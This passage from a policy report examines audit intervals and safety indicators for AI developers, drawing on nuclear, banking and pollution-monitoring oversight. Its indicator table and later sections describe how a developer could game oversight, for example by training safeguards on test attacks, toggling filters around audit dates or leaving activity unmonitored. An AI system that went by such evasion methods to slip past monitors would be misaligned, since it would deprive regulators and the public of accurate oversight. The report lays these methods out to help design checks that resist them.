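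| US banks; government | 12 months | 18 months | Assets below $3 billion, strong capital, good ratings, no enforcement order, no recent change of control | Federal bank regulators, within limits set by Congress | Failing any condition; regulators can also examine a bank early |
| Foreign ships under the Paris MoU; government | 10 to 12 months for standard risk, 5 to 6 for high risk | 24 to 36 months | Few defects, and good records for the company, country of registration and private surveyor | A shared formula, with some discretion for port officials | A worse risk profile, an overriding factor, or an unexpected factor if officials choose to inspect |
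| EU chemical sites; government | 1 year for upper-tier sites, 3 years for lower-tier sites | No fixed limit under a systematic appraisal | An appraisal of the hazards and the compliance record | The national authority | A serious complaint, accident, near miss or breach brings an extra inspection |
| EU medical-device makers; mainly private | 12 months, plus an unannounced audit at least every 5 years | 12 months | No extension available | The notified body, within limits set by law | No extension to cancel; a substantial change can bring an extra audit |

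## Indicators that could show an AI developer is performing well

Between audits, a regulator can track a company's safety performance through indicators, which are quantities measured regularly, for example every quarter. The American nuclear power industry has the most developed such system, but in one well-documented case, a plant's scores stayed good while acid corroded the lid of its reactor.

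### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000, after complaints that its earlier ratings were subjective and inconsistent. The NRC's *ROP Framework* divides plant safety into seven areas, called cornerstones, such as preventing events that could start an accident and protecting workers from radiation. Every quarter, each plant operator reports a set of indicators to the NRC, which publishes 16 of them and keeps those on security confidential.

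One indicator is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or nearly ten months of continuous running. Dividing by operating hours keeps a plant that was closed for half the year from looking safer just because it ran less. Other indicators cover emergency power, coolant leaks and emergency drills.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares each performance figure with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour. It also gives each of its inspectors' findings a colour, based on how much the problem adds to the risk.

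| Colour | Meaning for an indicator | Meaning for an inspection finding | NRC's response to the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance is as expected | Very low safety significance | No additional oversight |
| White | Outside the expected range, but safety objectives are met | Low to moderate significance | Oversight may increase |
| Yellow | Objectives are met with a minimal reduction in safety margin | Substantial significance | NRC must take specific action |
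| Red | A significant reduction in safety margin | High significance | NRC considers the loss of margin unacceptable |

NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to the colours. Its five main columns range from "Licensee Response", where the operator deals with its own minor problems, to "Unacceptable Performance". As a plant moves across the table, NRC can hold meetings with the operator, add inspections, order changes and finally suspend the operating licence. Because the table sets out the responses in advance, operators know what a decline will lead to, and officials have less room to make exceptions.

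Every plant also receives a minimum programme of "baseline" inspections. Inspectors check that the operator's figures are accurate, examine areas the indicators don't cover, and review how well the operator finds and corrects its own problems. A plant's poor scores lead to more inspection, but good scores never reduce inspection below the baseline. NRC now generally reserves fines for offences such as deliberately misreporting data or punishing workers who raise safety concerns, which would deprive it of the information it needs.

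The baseline amount of inspection can itself change. According to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a typical site with two reactors received 2,012 hours of baseline inspection a year. NRC staff had planned to write better indicators first and then cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered. They dropped plans for a complete rewrite of the indicators after the industry told them that NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. They recommended cutting inspections anyway, mainly because the industry's record had improved. Since 2020, for example, plants had about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year as in the programme's first five years.

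NRC's commissioners approved the changes on 25 March 2026. The changes and other measures, some of them still proposals, would together reduce baseline hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commissioners also asked for a review of the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes, and NRC aims to finish that review in December 2028. The cut rewards the whole industry for its average performance, and NRC staff acknowledged that some of the trends they relied on did not measure the performance of any particular reactor.

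### Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water at that spot, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that it had gone undetected for at least four years.

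The Reactor Oversight Process was in force for almost two of those years, and Davis-Besse received only green ratings during that time. One of the indicators measured coolant leaks. The plant was allowed to leak up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and the indicator stayed green up to half a gallon. From mid-1999, the plant was leaking between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. That was well within the green range, but it was up to four times the plant's earlier rate of about 0.06 gallons. The indicator would have turned white only at about eight times the earlier rate.

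The leak had briefly been larger. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says that if NRC had been using the indicator in 1999, it would have turned white when the rate reached 0.8 gallons a minute. That would have led to an extra inspection. But most of the water was coming from a faulty valve, which masked the smaller leak at the lid. The operator, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve that year, and NRC judged its efforts to reduce the leak effective. An extra inspection might easily have reached the same conclusion.

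A lower threshold would have helped only somewhat, because tests had shown that boric acid from a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could still eat through about four inches of steel a year.

There were other signs of trouble, but no indicator covered them. Staff cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month but began clogging within days. In 1999, a laboratory found fine rust particles in the filters and suspected a small steam leak. NRC's inspectors knew about many of these signs but looked at each separately and accepted FirstEnergy's explanations. After April 2000, the leaks no longer appeared in inspection reports, because the new process limited the reports to issues of more than minor significance.

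GAO found that NRC also inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. NRC's regional office was short of staff and concentrated on plants with known problems. About two and a half years passed between inspections of how Davis-Besse corrected its faults. FirstEnergy's own quality auditors praised the cleaning of the lid in 2000, although the cleaners had left some of the acid behind. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid or watched the videotapes of it.

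NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. NRC required operators to examine reactor lids more thoroughly and trained inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. It also told inspectors to review all of a plant's problem reports and check the previous five years for recurring faults. GAO expected the new inspection work to add at least 200 hours per reactor each year.

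One of GAO's main recommendations was that NRC develop a way to assess safety culture, meaning the priority an organisation gives to safety. NRC rejected this, arguing that it would involve NRC in managing the plants. GAO replied that NRC would only be analysing data for early signs of decline. In October 2003, NRC officials had discussed possible indicators, including how often problems recur, how quickly operators correct them and how many temporary modifications a plant has. An AI developer could measure all of these too.

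### Candidate indicators for AI developers

Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as security breaches. The public cares most about these, but serious events are rare, and counting them comes too late to prevent them. Early-warning indicators measure conditions that make harm more likely, such as overdue repairs. They provide more data, but their connection to harm is less certain. Even with decades of operating experience, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left out some thresholds for certain indicators because it could not tie them directly to risk data. AI regulators would have far less evidence, so their first thresholds would be largely guesswork.

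| Indicator | Past harm or early warning | Who holds the data | How an outsider could check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Incidents show past harm; near misses warn early | The developer; sometimes victims or customers | Compare reports with system logs and outside complaints | Classify incidents as minor, or look for fewer |
| Time to detect and report | Past performance, with some warning value | The developer | Use logs to establish when the fault began and who first knew | Delay the official date of discovery |
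| Findings closed on time | Early warning | The auditor and the developer | Retest a sample of closed findings | Close findings on paper, or negotiate long deadlines |
| Unapproved changes | Early warning | The developer's engineering systems | Match every logged change to an earlier approval | Give blanket approvals in advance |
| Safeguard test results | Early warning | Whoever runs the tests | Run secret tests on live services | Train the safeguards on the test questions |
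| Share of AI activity monitored | Early warning | The developer's infrastructure team | Compare monitoring records with computing records | Leave some activity out of the total |
| Security breaches | Past harm | The developer's security team, if it notices | Stage simulated break-ins | Record breaches as failed attempts |
| Staff reports | Early warning | Managers, internal reporting channels, sometimes the regulator | Interview and survey staff confidentially | Discourage reports, or handle them informally |

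A regulator should adjust the number of incidents for how much the developer's systems are used, as NRC does in its shutdown indicator. Suppose a developer has 12 incidents in a quarter when its AI agents work for 2 million hours, and 15 in a later quarter when they work for 5 million. The rate has halved, from six to three per million hours, but the public has suffered more incidents, so the regulator would need both the count and the rate. The developer could also lower the rate by running its agents on large numbers of trivial tasks.

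Near misses are events that would have caused serious harm if one more safeguard had failed. They are more common than serious incidents, so they should show a trend sooner. But a rise in reported near misses can mean either that the systems are becoming less safe or that staff are getting better at noticing problems. The regulator would have to read some of the reports to find out which.

Detection time can be calculated only for faults that someone has found. Suppose a developer finds nine faults after ten days each, while a tenth goes unnoticed for eleven months. Its average detection time is ten days until it finds the tenth fault, then rises to about 42 days, even though finding that fault made the developer safer. The median would stay at ten days and not reflect the eleven-month delay, so the developer should also report its longest detection time. It should report the time from discovery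 to reporting separately, because a company can find faults quickly but still take a long time to report them.

The auditor has its own list of findings, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's count when measuring how many were closed on time. It is harder to decide what counts as closed. At Davis-Besse, work orders recorded that staff had cleaned the reactor lid when they had not finished the job. An auditor could retest a sample of corrections and report how many had failed. It could also count findings that recurred after closure, which would reveal whether a company was fixing individual problems without finding their cause.

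The number of unapproved changes may be the easiest indicator to check thoroughly. If the developer's software automatically logs every change to its models, filters and staff permissions, an auditor can compare the whole log, rather than a sample, with the record of approvals. Emergency changes need a separate category, since staff shouldn't have to wait for approval to switch off a dangerous service. A low count is reassuring only if reviewers scrutinize each request, because a company that approved every request within a minute would also have no unapproved changes.

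Safeguard tests measure how often a model's protections stop harmful requests. The result depends heavily on which attacks the testers use and which service they target. A score can also improve because the developer has trained its filters on last year's attacks. Each test therefore needs new attacks, and the auditor should choose which services to test.

A developer can report the share of its AI activity that it monitors, including its own staff's use of unreleased models, but a high percentage can still leave an important gap. The Next Web counted 133 million contractor chats without biological-weapon filters. If a developer handled 10 billion chats over the same period, those would be only 1.3% of the total, and it could report that its filters covered almost 99%. A list of what the filters don't cover, with reasons, would be more useful. "Monitored" also needs a definition, because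 a developer could save logs that nobody reads.

A low number of reported security breaches can mean either good security or poor detection, since a skilled thief tries to leave no trace. Simulated break-ins help show which. If testers break in ten times and the security team notices nine, a report of no real breaches deserves some trust, but it deserves very little if the team notices only two. The tests also give early warning by exposing weak detection before a real thief exploits it.

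Staff reports are the hardest to interpret. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its employees may be afraid to speak. The regulator could look at how quickly managers respond and whether the people who report concerns stay at the company. Anonymous surveys can also help. In November 2003, FirstEnergy was trying to improve its safety culture, and its Davis-Besse nuclear plant had been closed for well over a year. About 17% of the employees and contractors it surveyed that month thought that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality.

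The best indicators to start with seem to be how often a developer makes unapproved changes and how often it closes findings on time, because an outsider can check both against records. Incident counts and staff reports are also worth collecting, but a regulator shouldn't rank developers by them until it knows how thoroughly each developer looks for problems.

### Self-reported data and the incidents of 2026

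Most of these figures would come from the developers, as Illinois's quarterly risk summaries will. Two cases that became public in 2026 show how far such figures can be trusted.

The period that METR investigated in the Hugging Face case ended on 13 July. OpenAI had discovered its agents' activity by 20 July, when it copied their messages, and METR published its account on 26 August. A gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters began in May 2025. The company discovered it in April 2026, and it was public by August.

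Judging by these dates, OpenAI looks much faster than Anthropic at detecting faults, but the two faults were very different. A company that is attacked may notice and complain, whereas a missing filter can go unnoticed because everything appears to work normally. A regulator that ranked developers by detection time would favour those whose faults were easy to see.

Anthropic's case also shows that self-reported figures can be wrong without anyone lying. If the company had reported on its filters every quarter from June 2025 to March 2026, it could have stated in good faith four times in a row that they were working. A penalty for false reports would not have helped. But the regulator could require a developer that discovers such a fault to correct its old figures, much as companies restate their accounts. Anyone who had relied on the four reports would then learn that they were wrong.

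### How little a clean record proves

Even if the figures are accurate, a period without serious incidents says little about how often they will happen. Suppose incidents occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of having none in t years is e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

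e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

After one year with no recorded incidents, the 95% upper bound on a developer's incident rate is about three a year. After two such years it is 1.5 a year, and after ten it is 0.3. The true rate may well be much lower, but the clean record alone can't show that.

The hypothetical developer in the earlier calculation had to reduce its serious faults to one every eight years to justify doubling its audit interval. By the 3/t rule, it would need 24 years without a serious fault to show that it had done so. No company has been building frontier AI models for that long, and even if one had, its first models would provide little evidence about its current ones.

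Combining several companies' records helps less than it might seem to. If five developers each go a year without an incident, the upper bound on their average rate is 0.6 incidents per developer per year. That rate would still allow three incidents a year across the group, and one company could be responsible for all of them.

Imperfect detection weakens the evidence further. If a developer notices only half of its incidents, a year in which it notices none is compatible with up to six incidents. Detection quality therefore matters as much as the length of the record.

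More frequent events provide evidence faster. Suppose near misses are 30 times as common as serious incidents. Three months without a serious incident would give an upper bound of 12 serious incidents a year, which is almost useless. Three months without a near miss would give the same bound for near misses, which implies at most 0.4 serious incidents a year. However, nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it could change with each new model.

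A similar rule applies to safeguard tests. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about one in 1,000. That is far more precise than any incident record could be, but it holds only for attacks like those the testers tried.

### When an indicator becomes a target

People tend to improve whatever figure others judge them by, even if the thing it was supposed to measure doesn't improve. This is often called Goodhart's law. An AI developer would have a reason to do this if good indicators could earn it a longer audit interval. With audits at $2 million each, moving from a 12-month to a 24-month interval would save it $1 million a year in fees, as well as staff time.

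A developer can make its indicators look better without falsifying anything. If a regulator counts near misses, managers may stop encouraging people to report them. If it measures how quickly the company closes findings, engineers may fix the easy ones first and leave the dangerous ones until last. If it measures the percentage of activity that is monitored, the company might buy monitoring software for its busiest service, which raises the percentage most, even when a small internal project carries more risk.

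The Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows how easily people can treat a symptom instead of the problem. In July 1999 and again in April 2001, staff moved the points where the radiation monitors sampled the air. The filters then clogged less often, but the leak was still there. The NRC had set no target for filter changes, but if it had, moving the sampling points would have improved the plant's score.

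Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures rather than just confirm figures the company selected. This partly conflicts with the NRC's approach, in which operators know every threshold in advance. A regulator could publish the standard, such as stopping 99% of attacks, but keep the test attacks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for particular ones.

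Pairing indicators also helps if a developer would find it hard to game both at once. A developer may lower its count of near-miss reports by discouraging staff from making them, but a confidential staff survey could reveal this. Hurrying to close audit findings helps a developer meet deadlines, but more of its corrections should then fail when auditors retest them.

Regulators can also affect the figures. NRC staff supported their 2026 inspection cut partly by noting that the average yearly number of inspection findings worse than green had been about 70% lower since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014. They attributed much of the fall to improvements at the plants, but some of it came from a change in how NRC set thresholds for security findings. NRC also expects to document fewer green findings because the 2026 reforms change how inspectors screen minor problems. Operators must still correct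 those problems, but anyone who compares the number of findings before and after 2026 could mistake the change in record-keeping for an improvement in safety.

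## What happens when inspections become more or less frequent

Economists have tried to measure whether inspections make banks, factories and other workplaces behave more carefully. None of their studies concerns AI developers.

The effect of inspection frequency is hard to measure because inspectors usually go most often to the organisations that worry them most. An organisation inspected often may therefore look no better than one inspected rarely, even if the inspections help. The most useful studies look at cases where the frequency changed by chance, or because of a rule or an accident unrelated to the organisation's conduct.

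### Longer gaps between bank examinations

*The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) compares American banks on either side of the size limit below which well-rated banks can go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. It covers 1994 to 2012 and includes only banks that met every other condition for the longer interval, so all of them had good ratings and plenty of capital.

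During that period, Congress raised the limit from $250 million to $500 million in assets. A bank with $400 million therefore moved from the shorter interval to the longer one without changing size, which helped Rezende and Wu separate the effect of examinations from other effects of bank size.

In practice, a bank just below the limit waited about 98 days longer between examinations than one just above it. The table shows Rezende and Wu's estimates, in percentage points, of what would change if the interval were 100 days shorter. The last column covers only national banks, which have a single examining agency.

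| Measure | Average bank | Change after one year | Change after three years | Change after one year, national banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of shareholders' capital | 12% | +1.68 | No clear effect | About the same, but less certain |
| Share of loans overdue or no longer earning interest | 1% | −0.64 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Share of loans written off | 0.4% | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

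Banks' interest income did not change noticeably. Rezende and Wu conclude that examiners led banks to hold safer loans, which produced fewer losses. A simple comparison of the same banks that did not use the size limit to separate cause from effect showed almost no benefit from frequent examinations.

The fall of 0.64 points in overdue loans is surprisingly large for a difference of about three months, since it is nearly two thirds of the average. The estimates were even larger when Rezende and Wu looked only at banks close to the size limits. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but more frequent examinations reduced loan losses in each of their checks.

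According to Rezende and Wu's results, waiting six more months between examinations harmed even well-rated banks, which the FDIC's earlier analysis had suggested could safely wait that long. They did not compare this harm with the money and staff time that fewer examinations save, so the longer interval could still be worthwhile.

Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, objected that an early draft of that paper covered only small American banks and could not be generalised to large ones. Research on larger banks points in a similar direction to the evidence on small ones, although it measures how much attention supervisors give banks, not how often they examine them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* reports that the largest banks in each region, which receive more attention, hold safer loans than similar banks elsewhere, without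 lower growth or profits.

### A region that lost its supervisors

Savings and loan associations took deposits and traditionally lent money to home buyers. In 1983, the office that supervised them in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff resigned instead of moving, which left only two field supervisors to oversee almost 500 institutions. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

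*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses this accident to study what happens when supervision nearly stops. The number of examinations in the region fell by 28%, and most of those that still took place lasted less than a day. The legal rules stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered institutions in the region with those elsewhere.

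By the end of 1985, the less supervised institutions had increased riskier property lending and investment by about 7% of their assets, compared with the others. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital improved slightly, so a regulator who relied on that figure would have thought they were becoming safer. But it improved only because they made more use of accounting devices. Without those, their capital fell by about 1% of assets.

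Similar commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not take more risk, so the local economy is unlikely to have been responsible. Kandrac and Schlusche also compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, because neither state depended much on oil, and again found more risk-taking where supervision had weakened.

In early 1986, the other regional offices agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an earlier version of the paper that the increase in risk-taking stopped when the extra staff arrived. The help came too late for some institutions. By a rough calculation, the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. Weak supervision also made failures more expensive, because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

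The case shows the effect of a near-collapse in supervision, which is much more drastic than moving an inspection from every 12 months to every 18. The institutions had also just gained the legal right to make riskier investments. The staff who resigned were the ones who could demand corrections, while a separate group of examiners, who mostly checked the accounts for technical breaches, lost fewer people. The drop in examinations may therefore have mattered less than the loss of staff who could act on the findings.

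### More visits to workplaces and factories

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of the businesses it inspects at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected businesses had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages.

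The random selection makes this strong evidence that an inspection can prevent harm. But the study compared businesses that received a random inspection with businesses that did not, so it cannot show whether a second visit a year later would have achieved as much as the first, or whether visiting every six months would be better than visiting every year.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in India that tested frequency more directly. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator could not choose which factories in the group received the extra visits. Inspectors issued many more citations for breaking pollution standards, but the factories' compliance improved only slightly.

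An earlier version of the paper helps explain why. Duflo and colleagues reported in 2014 that the extra visits did not make inspectors any more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the legal limit. Regulation was costly mainly for those factories. The average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary inspection. A factory moderately over the limit could therefore be inspected again, and even cited again, and still have little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

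When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirty. Half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of the regulator and the factories, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. If that ratio held for extra visits, doubling inspections by adding random ones would increase the total reduction in pollution by only about a third.

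The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, so better monitoring might have improved its choices further. An AI regulator would oversee too few developers to save much effort by skipping some. But auditors could concentrate on the weakest areas inside each company, as internal auditors do, and keep a few random checks in case they were wrong about which areas were weakest.

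This result doesn't contradict the theory that random dates can motivate companies better than scheduled ones. In India, the important difference was that the regulator could no longer target the extra visits at the factories it suspected most.

### What companies do between known dates

For many years, a large share of American monitors for fine dust and soot ran only one day in six, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to check the air on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

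On average, the air was 1.6% dirtier on days without monitoring. The difference disappeared after a monitor closed, mainly because the air got worse on the days it used to take readings. There was also no difference around monitors for other pollutants with no legal limit, even though most of those monitors followed the same schedule.

The gap was more than 7% in places where pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual legal standard, and there was almost no gap where the air had recently been well within it. If pollution at ground level followed the same pattern, monitoring every sixth day would understate true pollution by just over 1% on average, but by more than 5% in the places closest to breaking the rules, where accuracy matters most.

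Local governments seem to have taken part. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Industries differed in how easily they could respond. Large gaps were more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and can move work to another day. Zou suggests coal plants would find this much harder because they often run around the clock.

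An AI developer would probably resemble the wood-product factories in some areas and the coal plants in others. Audit dates that the developer knows in advance are a greater problem for software settings than for staffing, because its engineers could switch on a filter the day before an auditor arrived and switch it off afterwards, but they could not quickly replace a safety team that had left.

More frequent monitoring may reduce this behaviour. Around sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. But the schedules were not assigned at random, and Zou found signs that some of the more frequent monitors could still be gamed. Any effect may also depend on the share of time under observation rather than the number of days between checks. A monitor that runs every sixth day covers almost 17% of the year, while a six-week yearly audit would cover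 less than 12%.

Continuous monitoring removes known inspection dates, but only if it keeps running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 environmental monitors across the United States went offline at convenient times, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who relies on a developer's automatic logs should therefore investigate any unexplained gaps in them.

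People can also tamper with the readings themselves. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when China automated its air monitors to prevent this. Reported levels of one common kind of particle pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The old figures had probably been too low, and taking false readings twice as often would not have corrected them.

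### Harsher treatment of repeat violators

Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators treat factories with a record of violations more severely. The worst become "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this escalation achieves. Their sample included 107,705 factories, according to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*

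The model represents how a factory decides when to invest in cleaner equipment. If regulators stopped treating repeat violators more harshly but kept fines at the same overall level, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To prevent that rise without treating repeat violators more harshly, they would have to raise fines by 519%.

Suppose a regulator fines factories $1 million for every violation. An owner who has one accident and repairs the equipment pays the same for that year as one who ignores a known fault. If the fine is instead $100,000 for the first violation and $5 million for the third, the careful owner pays much less, and the careless one has a strong reason to repair the fault before the third inspection. The regulator can then deter neglect without imposing large fines on everyone.

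Escalation can help even when inspections are already perfect. In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which inspectors visit in every period and find every violation. Extra visits would add nothing there, so any improvement comes from what the regulator does with the results.

The estimates of 164% and 519% come from a model of how factories respond to penalties. They are less certain than measured effects would be, because regulators did not abolish escalation for some factories and keep it for others.

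Giving officials more power does not always improve results either. Rezende and Wu describe research by the economist Ross Levine and colleagues, who compared banking systems across countries. In most countries, stronger supervisory powers went with slower development of the banking system and more corruption in lending. The research was about officials' legal powers, not how often they visited, and weak banking systems may lead governments to grant more power. The finding is still a reason to limit officials' discretion when penalties become large.

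Stricter supervision doesn't necessarily hold back business, however. *The death of a regulator* finds that savings institutions increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% after the United States closed their lenient regulator and a stricter one took over.

### When frequency matters

The bank and factory results seem to conflict. Examinations about 100 days closer together seem to have improved banks that were already well run, while twice as many inspections did little for Indian factories. One explanation is that the bank estimates are too high. Another is that the visits had very different consequences. A bank examiner reviews the whole institution, explains the problems to senior managers and gives a rating that affects how regulators treat the bank. Many of the Indian factories could ignore an extra citation with little penalty.

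The second explanation fits the other evidence better. Risk-taking rose in the American South when the people who could demand corrections left, and stopped rising when replacements arrived. Frequency therefore seems to matter most when inspectors can recognise a serious problem and make the company fix it. If they can't do both, better inspections or penalties would probably help more than a shorter interval.

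The case for more frequent inspections is also stronger when inspections are very rare. A company that expects no inspection for years has little reason to prepare for one, so a first visit can change a great deal. Each further visit probably adds less, but none of these studies tested enough intervals to show when more visits stop helping. We also can't tell from them whether 6, 12 or 18 months would be best in another industry.

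Economists still disagree about even the general value of supervision. *Supervising failing banks* (2026) describes its effectiveness in banking as "hotly debated" and says critics blame supervisors both for missing risks and for restricting credit too much.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

Researchers could measure the effects of these inspections because injuries, overdue loans and pollution are common. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rare, so a similar study of AI audits would have to rely on indicators that developers can manipulate more easily.

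The small number of companies is another obstacle. Rezende and Wu had data on more than 7,500 banks. If a regulator audited half of the few frontier AI developers every six months and the other half every twelve, one unusual company could determine the result.

AI auditors also have less power than the inspectors in these studies. The Illinois Act sets no deadline for acting on an auditor's recommendations, so extra audits there might have as little effect as the extra factory visits in India. But the public will see redacted versions of the Illinois audit reports, whereas bank examination reports are confidential. A developer that cares about its reputation may respond to publication even when the fine is small.

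The pace of change could make long intervals more dangerous for AI developers than for small banks. Savings institutions took more risk soon after a change in the law gave them new ways to do so. AI developers gain new ways to take risks whenever their models become more capable. But fast change could also make each audit less useful. Better bank examinations can affect loans that last for years, while a developer may replace a model soon after an auditor finds its faults. Improvements to the developer's procedures would probably last longer.

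Even a modest change in behaviour could affect the best interval. Lengthening the audit interval from 12 months to 18 would save the invented developer from the earlier calculation about $670,000 a year in fees. With a perfect auditor, the longer detection delay would add $2 million a year in harm. If less frequent audits also made its staff careless enough to cause 10% more faults, that would add another $600,000, almost as much as the saving in fees. The studies of banks and factories don't show whether 10% is too high or too low for an AI developer.

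## What regulators would have to do

With a fixed yearly audit, a regulator mainly has to check that each report arrives. If the interval can vary, someone has to decide how long each developer may go between audits, and needs reliable information to decide. That creates seven duties, and no authority in Illinois, California or the European Union has the powers to carry out all of them.

### The seven duties and who can carry them out now

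| Duty | Illinois | California | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the usual interval and the maximum | No; the legislature fixed one year, and the agency can only recommend changes | No; state law requires no audit | No; the Code of Practice sets intervals for companies' own work |
| Define indicators | No | No | Partly; it can request information but has no standard set of figures |
| Check raw data | No; only the auditor sees it | No | Yes, through document requests and access to models |
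| Decide on extensions | No | No | No |
| Order an audit after an incident | No | No | Partly; it can evaluate a model but not audit the company |
| Read unredacted reports | No; it receives the redacted copy | No; there is no required audit report | Mostly, for companies' own model reports |
| Discipline auditors | No | Yes, once its new rules are in force | No |

Like American banking law, an AI law could set a maximum interval between audits and let officials shorten the interval quickly. Exceeding the maximum would require new legislation.

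The regulator also has to define each indicator precisely enough to compare companies. Illinois will receive summaries of developers' internal risk assessments every three months, but each developer decides what its assessment measures. If one developer counts every blocked attack as a near miss and another counts only those that got past two safeguards, their totals can't be compared.

Checking raw data requires staff who can read it and a right to choose what they see. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't need the company's permission, but a company can limit outside assessors' access by contract, as OpenAI has done with its new ones. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces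 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

The EU comes closest to having those powers. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to source code. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to fine developers that break these rules. But the evaluation examines a model, so it might not reveal that the company's approval procedure had stopped working.

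Redactions matter more when the interval between audits depends on the results. If an auditor found that a developer had missed its deadline for repairing a security fault, the developer might remove that finding from the audit report to protect its security. Illinois officials would receive the same redacted copy as the public, so they could not tell that the developer had missed the deadline. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let California's Attorney General see the full report on request.

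Nobody in the three jurisdictions can extend an AI developer's audit interval, so no law yet sets out who would decide, what evidence they would need or how they could reverse the decision. Lawmakers have done more on the power to discipline auditors, because California passed two laws on it in September 2026.

### California's laws on auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying the state can't let industry "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

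Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the tests and methods they plan to use. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

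The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must address poor work, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, missing records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods, funding and governance. It can redact this report to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

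The law doesn't say how long an auditor's designation lasts. An early draft limited it to three years, after which the auditor would have had to qualify again. The agency could set a time limit in its own rules, and probably should, since an auditor's best specialists may leave soon after it qualifies.

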